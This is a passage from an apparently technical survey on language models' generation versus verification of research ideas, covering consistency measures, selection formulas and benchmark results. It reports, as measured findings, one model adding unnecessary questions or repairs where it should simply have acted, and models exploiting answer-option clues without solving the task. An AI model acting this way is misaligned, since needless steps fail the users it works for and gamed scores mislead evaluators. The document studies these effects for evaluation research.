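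Bay and Yearick conclude that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer, not generating one. In *Re-Search*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion. They gave six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the research problem of a recent machine-learning paper. Each model had to work out the paper's main idea by asking yes-or-no questions, which another model answered from the full text. Weaker models could often recognise a good question or idea that they had not produced.

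These conclusions are compatible, because whichever is smaller, coverage or selection, limits their product most. Bay and Yearick's evidence includes the thousands of attempts that Brown and colleagues recorded, where coverage was close to 1 and only selection could improve. In the game that Gao and colleagues designed, the models had to find one idea among a vast number of possible ideas, so coverage was low. A research project is usually closer to the second case. Few teams would write down 10,000 next steps for one decision, and those that did would not have the resources to test them all.

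### Options of graded value

So far, options have been either good or bad. Most research options are worth something, and an agent that misses the best one may still choose a decent one. If the true values of the proposals and the agent's ratings both follow normal distributions, the expected value of the chosen option is

mean + r × σ × Eₙ

The mean is the average true value of the agent's proposals, and σ, their spread, is the standard deviation of those values. The correlation between the agent's ratings and the true values is r. Eₙ is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The formula follows because the highest of n ratings is, on average, Eₙ standard deviations above the mean rating, and an option rated one standard deviation above the mean has a true value that is, on average,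 r × σ above the mean value. Animal breeders use the same product, r × σ × Eₙ, to predict how much a herd will improve from breeding only its best members.

If a judge with a correlation of 0.7 chooses from five proposals with a spread of 1, the chosen option is worth 0.7 × 1 × 1.16 = 0.81 more than the average proposal. If the spread is 0.5, the gain is only 0.41, because the proposals differ less, even though the judge is equally good. Going from five to ten proposals with a spread of 1 raises the gain from 0.81 to 1.08, about as much as improving the correlation from 0.7 to 0.9. Repetition among the proposals reduces Eₙ, so if the five proposals amount to two distinct ideas, the gain at a spread of 1 is 0.39.

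A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to picking the better option from about 75% of random pairs. We can therefore estimate r from a forced-choice probe, but the score does not depend on the mean or spread of the agent's own proposals. A second agent with the same correlation and spread as the first, but whose proposals are worth 1 less on average, would get the same score on the probe. Without a list, its chosen option would have an expected value of −1 + 0.81 = −0.19, which is worse than picking one of the first agent's proposals at random.

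The score depends on how far apart the supplied options are, because it is easier to choose correctly when the gap is large. Tong and colleagues built their pairs of papers so that one had significantly more citations than the other. A judge will be more accurate on such pairs than on pairs with similar citation counts.

### How an agent's own list differs from a supplied one

The worked examples assume that the set of good options is fixed, that the agent judges its own proposals as accurately as supplied ones, and that its mistakes in judging are independent of its mistakes in proposing. Each assumption affects the gap, which is the forced-choice score minus unaided success.

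The gap narrows when many different options are good. Suppose each proposal has a 5% chance of being the reference option and a 5% chance of being each of three other equally good options. Ten independent proposals then have a 40% chance of including the reference option, but an 89% chance of including at least one of the four good options. Selection also improves, because an agent that passes over one good option may pick another. *Priced Guidance*, which puts a lower bound on the chance that a model proposes a particular paper's idea unaided, notes that this chance can be tiny even for a model that proposes good ideas of its own.

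Abundance can also lower the forced-choice score. If a distractor is as good as the reference option, a model that picks it loses a point without having made a mistake. The probe then underestimates the model's judgement, and the gap looks smaller than it would under fair scoring.

Correlated errors usually widen the gap. A researcher who believes that the test code is sound will not propose checking it, and will also think a pointless retraining run is sensible. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect on logic puzzles, mathematics and questions of fact, using 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of another family check them. The more similar two models' answers were, the more often one accepted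 the other's mistakes. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers.

Adding a second judge helps only partly, because different models make many of the same errors. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

Part of Lu and colleagues' result may have another explanation. When solving problems, the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models checked their own work unprompted in 96% and 73% of their outputs, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check of the Qwen3 and DeepSeek outputs therefore had less left to find. Even a single proposal from a model that checks itself has already gone through some selection, so the two steps are not fully separate, and the model's measured chance of making a good proposal partly reflects its judgement.

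A different correlation, between coverage and selection, narrows the gap. An agent that knows a subject well will both propose and judge options in it better, and Lu and colleagues found that tasks that were easy to solve tended to be easy to check. Suppose coverage is 0.25 and selection 0.95 in half of all decisions, and 0.05 and 0.65 in the other half. The averages are again 0.15 and 0.80. Multiplying them would give 12%, but actual success is 13.5%, because the agent has good options to choose from mainly when it is also good at choosing.

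An agent can also judge with more information than it had when proposing. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several reasons why a model can usefully check its own work. The model can compare several attempts to find disagreements, and it can look up a source or repeat a calculation to settle a specific claim. These advantages also narrow the gap, unless the model has the same help when it takes the forced-choice probe.

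An agent's own options may be harder to tell apart than supplied ones, because they come from the same knowledge and habits and so may differ less in value. This would widen the gap. The example with a spread of 0.5 did not account for this difficulty, because it kept the correlation at 0.7. If the judge's errors stay the same size while the spread halves, the correlation falls to 0.44, and the gain from choosing among five proposals is 0.26 instead of 0.41. The judge would then pick the better option in about 64% of random pairs instead of 75%.

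Researchers call the gain a model gets from choosing among its own answers the "generation-verification gap". *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines it generally, for any pair of generator and verifier. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a simple version, in which the gap is positive if picking from n of a model's own answers is more accurate than taking a single answer. In the example with ten independent proposals, this gap is 44% − 15% = 29 points. The gap between the forced-choice score and unaided success is a different quantity, 80% − 44% = 36 points. Better selection from the agent's own list increases the first gap and reduces the second.

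The generation-verification gap was close to zero in many older models. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4-turbo write several answers to each mathematics, factual or open-ended question, then choose the best one. In 54 of 56 tests, the chosen answers were not significantly better than randomly picked ones. On school mathematics, for example, choosing raised the accuracy of Llama-3 70B from 77.7% to 78.8%. This does not prove that the models were poor judges, because choosing cannot help when a model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong.

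More recent models can often identify their own weak work, at least when it is next to something better. Underwood and colleagues collected poor answers that models had written in the voice of a past period, then had each model choose between its own answer and an authentic text. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, chose the authentic text in 71 to 84% of cases. However, the test supplied the good option, so the models did not have to find the best of ten attempts of their own.

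Gao and colleagues compared the two kinds of list directly. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, chose each of its first 30 questions from four candidates. A panel of language models then rated GPT-OSS-120B's guess at the paper's idea on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Source of the questions | How GPT-OSS-120B chose | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One question of its own | No choice | 4.16 |
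| Four questions of its own | Its own judgement | 4.57 |
| One question from each of four models | At random | 4.43 |
| One question from each of four models | Its own judgement | 5.20 |

Compared with a random pick from the same list, the model scored 0.41 points higher when it chose among its own questions and 0.77 points higher when it chose from the mixed list. The judge and the number of candidates were the same for both lists, so in the formula for graded options, r × σ was about half as large for the model's own list. The comparison is rough because the game repeats the choice 30 times and each answer influences later questions.

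## Language models asked to answer and asked to check

Choosing among its own proposals, as GPT-OSS-120B did with its four questions, helps an agent only if it sometimes rejects what it has proposed. Much of the research on how language models check answers treats such disagreement as a fault to fix. This research measures generator-validator consistency, which is how often a model's judgment when checking an answer agrees with what it generated.

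*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024) introduced the measure. In its example, from September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for the sum of 7 and 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false.

### Agreement with one's own answer

If a model is shown its own answers and asked whether they are correct, it can score 100% for consistency by calling everything correct. Li and colleagues prevented this in two ways. In some tasks, they asked at random for a correct or an incorrect answer, then had the model judge the result. The model was consistent if it judged the answer correct when they had asked for a correct one, and incorrect when they had asked for an incorrect one. In other tasks, the model chose between its own answer and another text, shown in random order. For example,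 it rewrote a sentence to make it funnier, then picked the funnier of the two versions. In both kinds of task, a model that ignored the content would be consistent half the time.

In June 2023, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, about halfway between guessing and full agreement. GPT-3.5 reached 79% and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 60%. Consistency varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 was consistent on 95% of trivia questions but only 62% of puzzles that involved changing one number in a sum such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 to reach a new total.

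When a model's answer and its check disagree, either could be wrong. For example, a model may fail to make a sentence funnier and then correctly prefer the original. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and judges any answer correctly 90% of the time. On the simple version of the measure, its consistency is 74%, because 72% of its answers are right and approved, and another 2% are wrong but approved by mistake. With perfect judgement, its consistency would rise only to 80%, because it would reject all its wrong answers. If it approved everything, its consistency would be 100%, but it would gain nothing from checking because the check would never remove an answer.

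Li and colleagues tried to reduce the inconsistency through training. They collected Alpaca-30B's answers and verdicts, discarded the pairs in which the two disagreed, and trained the model on the rest without telling it which answers were right. They then repeated the procedure with the trained model. Consistency rose from 60% to 93%, but it had already reached 65% before training, mainly because the model was allowed to reason step by step on the two arithmetic tasks. Training on all the pairs, including those that disagreed, produced no gain.

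The answers themselves also improved on average. That makes sense if agreement is at least weak evidence of correctness, and on trivia questions the consistent answers were indeed right more often than the inconsistent ones. But the number puzzles show how far consistency and correctness can come apart:

| Rounds of training | Consistency | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 44.1% |
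| One | 82.4% | 63.1% |
| Two | 96.9% | 62.5% |
| Three | 97.0% | 47.5% |

In the third round, the model lost almost all of its gain in correct answers, while its consistency stayed as high as before.

### Ranking every candidate answer

This measure covers only the answers a model actually gives. It therefore misses the case that matters most for unaided research, a good answer that the model would accept but does not produce. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, used a stricter definition that covers every candidate answer, including unlikely ones. Each candidate a gets two scores:

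generator score = log[ p(a) / (1 − p(a)) ]

validator score = log[ p(Yes) / p(No) ]

Here p(a) is the probability that the model's reply starts with the first token of a. The other two are the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" when the model is asked whether a is right. Consistency is the correlation between the two scores over all questions and candidates. It is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

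Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, sometimes accepted answers it was unlikely to generate and sometimes rejected answers it was likely to generate. It favoured "Yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but was unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". It answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit, even though "fruit" was its most likely completion for olives. The poodle case resembles the researcher who would approve of re-running the old model but does not think of it.

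In this category task, the correlation between how likely Gemma-2-2B was to give an answer and how firmly it endorsed that answer was 0.76 over all candidates. Part of that correlation arises only because both scores tend to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Among correct answers alone, the correlation was 0.55 in the category task, 0.19 for trivia, and 0.06 for predicting the last word of a passage. The two scores therefore had little relation to each other in the last two tasks once incorrect answers were excluded.

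To bring the scores into line, the researchers showed the model pairs of candidates and trained it to give a higher probability of "Yes" to the one it was likelier to generate. For each pair, training reduces

−log σ( β [ log p(Yes | likelier candidate) − log p(Yes | less likely candidate) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The correlation rose by an average of 0.32 across Gemma-2-2B and two Llama models with 3 billion parameters.

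Again, agreement did not guarantee quality. On trivia questions, Gemma-2-2B's correlation among correct answers rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 64% to 40%. It also became much less likely to produce correct answers, as its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.53 to 0.10. This measure is 1 if the correct answer is always the model's most likely reply and 0.5 if it is always the second. The Llama models had no comparable drop in the quality of the answers they generated.

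### Valid answers that models rarely give

Even a perfect model would fail this stricter test. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, so a good checker should accept both, but most people say "heart attack". The same problem arises when a question has several distinct answers. Oganesson is a noble gas, for example, but few people would mention it if asked to name one. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a correction for this in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*.

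They imagine a rational agent that is unsure which answers are valid. Asked for a right answer, it gives only one that it believes valid. Asked for a wrong answer, it gives only one that it believes invalid. For a particular answer, let V be the probability the agent assigns to its being valid. Let G be the chance that the agent gives this answer when asked for a right one, and W the chance that it gives it when asked for a wrong one. Then

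G = V × g and W = (1 − V) × w

where g is how often the agent picks this answer when it believes the answer valid and wants a right one, and w is how often it picks it when it believes the answer invalid and wants a wrong one. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

V / (1 − V) = (G / W) × (w / g)

If an answer is equally common in both roles, w and g cancel, and the agent's confidence in that answer should match G / W, however rarely the agent gives it.

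Suppose the agent is 95% sure that helium is a noble gas and equally sure that oganesson is. It names helium 40% of the time when helium fits the request, and oganesson 0.1% of the time. For helium, G is 0.38 and W is 0.02. For oganesson, G is 0.00095 and W is 0.00005. G is 400 times larger for helium, but G / W is 19 for both, which equals 0.95 / 0.05.

A language model is not a rational agent, and nobody can observe w / g, so the researchers assumed that this ratio is close to 1. They estimated W either by asking the model for an incorrect answer or by using the probability it gives the text without a question. They tested how often the generator score ranked a correct response above an incorrect one to the same prompt. This is selection accuracy on pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The table gives the result from the better of these two corrections for each task, before any training.

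| Task | Model | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | Gemma-2-9b-it | 57.5% | 81.0% |
| Writing Python functions | Gemma-4-31b-it | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| Naming members of a category | Gemma-2-9b-it | 66.9% | 81.2% |

For the Python task, the researchers put the variable names in every correct solution in capitals, which made the code unusual but not wrong. Much of what looks like poor judgement in a generator is therefore a bias towards common wording.

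The researchers also trained models with the corrected score, teaching the generator to rank responses as the validator does. *RankAlign* trains in the opposite direction. On the Python task, Gemma-4-31b-it rose from 72.9% to 94.2%, and the correlation between its two scores rose from 0.22 to 0.76. With Qwen-3.5-9B on the same task, ordinary training on labelled examples did better than the new method, reaching 94.1% compared with 88.9%. All these scores come from fixed sets of responses, so they do not show whether the model's own first answer improves.

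The correction shows that a model can rate an answer highly even if it almost never generates it, as with an overlooked research step. The correction does not make the model more likely to propose the step, because coverage depends on the uncorrected probability. If a model writes "re-run the old model" in one of every thousand proposals, a list of ten independent proposals will include it about 1% of the time, however highly the model rates the step when shown it.

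### Consistency and mistakes in ten models

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten more capable models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They took questions from five benchmarks and had each model name the concept behind each question, such as Bayes' rule. This produced 491 concepts and 3,951 trials. In every trial, a model wrote something that had to meet a stated condition, then judged whether it did. For example, it altered a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to answer it. In other tests, it gave an example of a concept and later judged whether the example fitted, or wrote deliberately flawed reasoning and later judged that reasoning.

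Because the 12 tests have different chance levels, the researchers report

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Models averaged 0.89 when judging their own single examples of a concept and 0.60 when judging lists of examples. When they had to write an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judge it, their average was −0.08, about the level of guessing. GPT-4o, one of the older models, agreed with itself almost perfectly on several tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on closely related ones. Newer models are therefore not always more consistent.

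The researchers then compared consistency with medical mistakes that language models had made and doctors had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjustment for medical knowledge. A rise of 0.1 in the consistency score was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The analysis includes 440 combinations of model and medical concept, but the relation holds only between models, so the effective sample is ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66).

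The relation also became much weaker when the researchers left out the test on incomplete reasoning. That test resembles a frequent mistake in triage, where a model's advice is broadly right but omits the warning signs that mean a patient should go to hospital. If a model writes incomplete advice and then endorses it, its check has missed what its answer left out. Another possible reason is that some models tend to say yes to everything, and Mancoridis and Hitzig could not fully separate this tendency from consistency. Either way, a high consistency score does not justify trusting a model's review of its own research plan.

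### Generating better than understanding

So far, the comparisons have been between a model's answers and its own verdicts. West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, compared both with people. They proposed that models learn to generate expert-like output without needing to understand it, whereas people usually have to understand something before they can produce it at an expert level. Let g be performance at generating, u performance at understanding, and ε some sizeable margin. Their hypothesis for a task is

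if g(human) = g(model), then u(human) − u(model) > ε

"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, summaries, common sense and similar tasks. In the generation test, the models wrote responses and human workers judged whether they were correct. The workers also judged the datasets' reference responses, which people had written, to give the human score. In the understanding test, the models and the workers picked the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at picking, and on 7 both models did.

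GPT-4's accuracy at picking the right summary of a news article depended heavily on the wrong options. It was always right when those options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when their errors were subtle. People were accurate in both cases. GPT-4 could also fail simple questions about its own writing. It wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design.

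Two years later, Underwood and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested usually preferred authentic historical text to their own weak imitations, which looks like the opposite of West and colleagues' result. Underwood and colleagues note the conflict and suggest that historical imitation may be unusually easy to criticise and hard to produce, or that reasoning models may have changed the balance between generating and judging.

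The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the paradox compares models with people, while Underwood and colleagues compared each model with itself and have no human scores. Suppose a model writes acceptable answers 85% of the time and picks the right one 90% of the time, while people score 80% and 95%. The model is better at picking than at writing, but it still fits the paradox, because people write worse than the model and pick better. This happened with images, where generating was less accurate than picking, but the models that did the picking still fell short of people.

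The wrong options also differed between the two studies. Underwood and colleagues used answers that had already received less than half marks, and a poor imitation of Victorian prose may be easier to reject than a summary with one subtle error. Neither study used the other's test, so the effect of changing the models is hard to separate from the effect of changing the task.

Reasoning could still have widened the gap between selecting options and writing them. A reasoning model can examine each option at length before it chooses, and Lu and colleagues found that some such models check their work without being told to. But reasoning may have improved writing as well, in which case the gap need not have grown. On the historical writing tasks, GPT-4o scored 26.0, GPT-4.1 scored 44.0, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, on a scale where authentic passages average 90.

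### Picking an answer without the question

West and colleagues lowered GPT-4's score from 100% to 19% by changing only the wrong options, so a selection score depends heavily on the wrong answers offered. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues explain why. When a model answers freely, it receives only the question, and the evaluator has to decide whether its response is one of the possible correct answers. In a multiple-choice test, the model also receives one correct answer and several wrong ones, and the evaluator checks only whether it returned the correct one. The model can therefore succeed by using any difference between the correct answer and the wrong ones, without having to produce a correct answer itself.

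To show how large such differences are, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They tested it on items it had not trained on.

| Dataset | Guessing | Options without the question |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU (examination questions) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
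| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Attempts to repair a dataset can backfire. After critics found that people could answer TruthfulQA by looking for the odd one out, its makers cut each item to one right and one wrong answer. The table uses this version. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which should make it harder, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra options, and these are easier to tell from the correct answers. The same problem could arise in research probes when a language model writes the distractors.

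These figures show only that the options contain clues to the answer, and they are minimums because a better classifier might find more. They do not show that models normally rely on those clues. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% when given only the MMLU-Pro options, and a model that can read the question may not need the clues.

Hiding the question also fails to detect shortcuts that depend on the question. Someone who cannot solve cubic equations can still find which of 3, 4, 5 and 6 solves x³ + x = 130 by trying each number until 5 works. This is a valid check and exploits no flaw in the list, but without the list the person would have had nothing to check. Similarly, the most likely shortcut in a research probe is for the model to work out the merits of a step that somebody else thought of.

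Chandak and colleagues measured the combined effect on hard mathematics problems by comparing Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice results with its results on the same problems without listed answers. Agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the correct option for a problem it could not solve without the list. In their alternative, answer matching, the model answers without seeing any options, and a second model compares its response with a reference answer. Even when the second model had 1.7 billion parameters, agreement with the true results was 0.97.

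### Listed and free answers to the same questions

Direct comparisons from 2026 show that the benefit of seeing a list of options varies widely. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search about details in that day's BBC reports. For one day's questions, they collected 850 pairs of answers, one given with five options and one without. Three language models graded the answers given without options, and all three agreed on 95% of them. The chatbots were right 86.9% of the time with options and 70.2 to 71.1% without, depending on the grader.

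Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, found much smaller differences between writing a full response and picking one from four candidates on 1,080 planning problems. In one type of problem, a group has to choose an apartment but has not said how it ranks two of its preferences. If the same apartment is best under either ranking, the model should choose it. If not, it should ask. If no apartment meets the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them. An exact solver determined the correct responses.

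The last column of the table shows the score a model would get when choosing from a list if it knew only the answers it could produce without the list and guessed at random on the rest.

| Test | Model | Free | With a list | Free plus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Six chatbots together | 70–71% | 86.9% | 76–77% |
| Planning | GPT-6 Astra | 94.6% | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| Planning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 96.8% | 96.7% |
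| Planning | Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.5% | 83.1% | 90.6% |

Guessing explains all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain on the planning problems, but only about six of the 16 points gained in the news test. Even if the chatbots had narrowed every missed question down to two options before guessing, they would have reached only about 85%. The list of options must have helped them find or recognise answers, as it helps medical students.

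The tasks differ in how much searching they require. A planning problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a capable model can work out the answer with or without a list. The news questions required the chatbots to find a particular report, and most of their errors in the main study came from failing to find it or relying on another source. The gap also varied by model. It was 22 points for GPT-4o mini, 13 for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro, though Gemini 3 Pro answered fewer questions.

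Claude Sonnet 5 did worse with the list than without it, responding with an unnecessary question or repair in 174 of the 540 cases where it should simply have acted, up from 89. Perhaps having to write an answer led the model to look for an action that would work, while the list let it choose a question that only sounded sensible. This explanation is untested, but the result shows that a selection score can also understate how well a model does unaided.

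Small changes in the instructions can make a small gap look large. Under the original instructions for the planning problems, only 51% of GPT-6 Astra's free responses were fully correct. In many of the others, it made the right decision but left out a required field or put its answer in the wrong place. When the instructions specified what a complete response had to contain, its score on the same tasks rose to 94%. Comparing its original score with its score when given the list would have suggested a gap of about 47 points instead of 3. Any test of free research proposals can have this problem if the instructions do not specify how detailed a proposal has to be.

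A gap matters less if it leaves the ranking of models unchanged. The six news chatbots ranked in the same order with and without options. But Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank when they answered without options. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is better can therefore sometimes rely on multiple-choice questions.

### When several answers are good

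Most of these tests have one right answer, or a set of right answers that a program can check. Research decisions often have several good answers of unequal value, so a model's choice can differ from its own proposal without either being wrong. Suppose a model is asked what to do about the fall from 44% to 31% and proposes reading fifty of the wrong answers. When offered a choice between that step and re-running the old model, it chooses the re-run. Under the definition that Li and colleagues used for paired texts, the model is inconsistent. But both steps are sensible, and the model has recognised one that takes less work and that it had not proposed. A more consistent model might have kept its original proposal when offered the same choice.

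The correction for rarely given answers comes closest to covering such cases because it allows a question to have many valid answers, but it treats each answer as either valid or invalid. A consistent model would have to accept both re-running the old model and reading fifty wrong answers, and the correction has no way to represent one as a better use of the afternoon.

Answer matching has a related limit. It works when a question is specific enough to have one correct answer, apart from differences in wording, and Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were not. They also mention tasks where matching is the wrong method, such as drawing a network that contains a loop. Checking for a loop is easy, but comparing the drawing with a reference drawing is hard and would reject most correct ones. A research proposal can also be good without resembling the reference, but a quick check can't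 settle whether it is good.

In these paired tests, giving models a list of options changed their scores by between -4 and +22 points. So subtracting a fixed amount from a selection score would not reliably estimate what a model can do unaided, even on questions with settled answers. Measuring the gap for research requires tasks built from research material, such as the selection and generation tasks that Zhao and colleagues based on the same papers.

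## Research judgement when the options are supplied

When language models choose between research options somebody else wrote, their scores range from no better than guessing to above 80%. Four tests from 2026 cover most of this range. Baig and colleagues asked models which of two AI safety proposals a researcher had preferred, and Trehan and Chopra asked which of two directions a machine-learning project should take next. Tong and colleagues asked which of two papers had more citations. In *ForeSci*, Tian, Yin and colleagues gave models the AI literature up to a cut-off date and asked, among other things, which of several directions would gain momentum afterwards.

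| Test | Who wrote the options | Reference option | Items | Guessing | Model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety proposals (TASTE) | Claude Opus 4.6 | The proposal one researcher scored at least 2 points higher, out of 5 | 92 pairs | 50% | 41–60% |
| Next direction | Authors of machine-learning papers | The direction the project's own authors recommended | 80 pairs | 25% | 45.0–67.5% |
| Citations (SciJudgeBench) | Authors of published papers | The more cited paper | 1,000 pairs | 25% | 81.6% (GPT-5.4), 82.7% (trained judge) |
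| Later research (ForeSci) | A language model, with experts revising | What later papers pursued | 500 tasks | Varies by task | 0.59–0.66, not a share of correct answers |

Guessing scores 25% in the two tests that require the same choice in both orders.

### Scores, chance and human judges

For the safety test, ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who scored it alone, discussed it in pairs, and then revised their scores. The test uses only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. Of 19 models, Claude Fable 5 agreed with that researcher most often, on 60% of the pairs. Kimi K3 agreed on 59%, Claude Opus 5 on 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol on 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 41%.

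With 92 pairs, a score has a standard error of about five points. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average, so Fable 5's result alone is weak evidence that it can do the task. Its other results are more convincing. Its score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69% when shown those questions and 61% without them.

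When Baig and colleagues had models score one proposal at a time, Fable 5 improved from 46% to 58% as it reasoned for longer, and no other model clearly improved. At 58%, Fable 5 did almost as well as when it saw both proposals together.

Baig and colleagues estimated the 77% figure for human researchers from scores of individual proposals, without having anyone take the test. Often only one researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. For each proposal, they therefore took a score from a randomly chosen researcher who had not discussed it with the original researcher, and checked whether the same proposal came out ahead. Excluding ties left 85 pairs. Because the two scores could come from different people, the 77% is more comparable to Fable 5's 58% on the test with one proposal at a time. On the 50 pairs where a second researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

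The size of the human lead also depends on a few proposals. Four of the 50 proposals in the test appear in ten pairs each. Removing those pairs leaves 52, on which the human estimate is about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. This reduces the gap from 17 points to 8.

Trehan and Chopra tested eight models on choosing a next direction. The last column of the table gives the share of correct choices, averaged over the two orders of each pair. A pair where the choice changed with the order counts as half correct, because the model picked the authors' direction in only one order.

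| Model | Authors' direction both times | Distractor both times | Choice changed with the order | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% | 57% |
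| Qwen3 Max | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 55% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50% |

Opus 4.5 beats Haiku 4.5 by five points in the first column but not in the last. Its advantage comes from choosing more consistently.

Ten people also tried 23 of the 80 pairs and picked the authors' direction in 58 of 95 choices, or 61.1%. This figure cannot be compared with the first column, because each person saw a pair in only one order, so guessing scores 50% instead of 25%. The last column puts the models on the same scale, but the 23 pairs were a filtered subset, and people could skip any they found unclear or outside their expertise, which they did 13 times. Three participants made 55 of the 95 choices. The participants had a median of three years' experience in machine learning, and only two had reached a doctorate or a postdoctoral post. The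 pilot therefore gives little idea of how experts would score.

On citations, GPT-5.4 picked the right paper in both orders for 81.6% of the pairs, ahead of MiniMax-M3 (78.5%), GLM-5.1 (76.4%) and DeepSeek-v3.2 (68.7%). Its average over the two orders must lie between 82% and 91%, depending on how many of its misses came from changing its pick when the order was reversed. Tong and colleagues also trained open models on such pairs. Qwen3-30B rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. Qwen3-4B rose from 58.1% to 77.3%, and they also used the trained version to train an idea generator. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored only 5.3% before training, probably because it nearly always chose the same position; random guessing would score about 25%.

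### How far apart the options are

The proposals in the safety test are hard to tell apart in quality partly because filtering had already removed weak ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and automated filters cut these to 20. An agent then picked three, favouring variety and similarity to proposals written by human researchers. In 72% of cases, the researchers gave a score of 2 or 3 out of 5. When they scored independently, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

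Researchers agreed more often on a pair of proposals when the first researcher's scores for them were further apart. Baig and colleagues compared strongly confident judgements made after discussion with those of researchers who had not taken part in it. For proposals that answered the same question, agreement was 68%, and it rose to 83% when the first researcher's scores differed by at least two points, though only 18 pairs met that condition. For proposals that answered different questions, it rose from 64% to 79%. Without the two-point rule, the test would have included many pairs on which people disagree.

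Tong and colleagues drew the pairs for the citation test from a much wider range, 2.1 million papers, and left out close calls. *LigBench* (2026), a test in which models compare research ideas on three criteria, attributes part of its models' errors to the difficulty of separating closely related ideas. A researcher who has narrowed a decision to two serious candidates faces that harder kind of choice, so 82% on the citation test is a poor guide to how well a model would make it.

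### What makes one option better

A judge can also score highly because the label is easy to predict. In one pair, the trained citation judge compared a paper on a training algorithm with one on producing varied training data, published a week later. It correctly chose the algorithm paper, reasoning that optimisation methods stay useful for longer in a field where ways of producing data change often. This is a sensible way to predict how many people will use a result, but it does little to show whether a particular team should have chosen the project.

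The judge also read abstracts of finished papers, which usually report what worked, while someone choosing a project has no results to read. GPT-5.4 may also have recognised some of the papers, especially the well-known ones, since the main test uses papers from 2024 or earlier. But recognition cannot explain everything the trained judges learned. On papers from 2025, after the period covered by its training pairs, Qwen3-30B improved from 71.7% to 83.1%, and the trained models' gains persisted on papers published after the original models' release.

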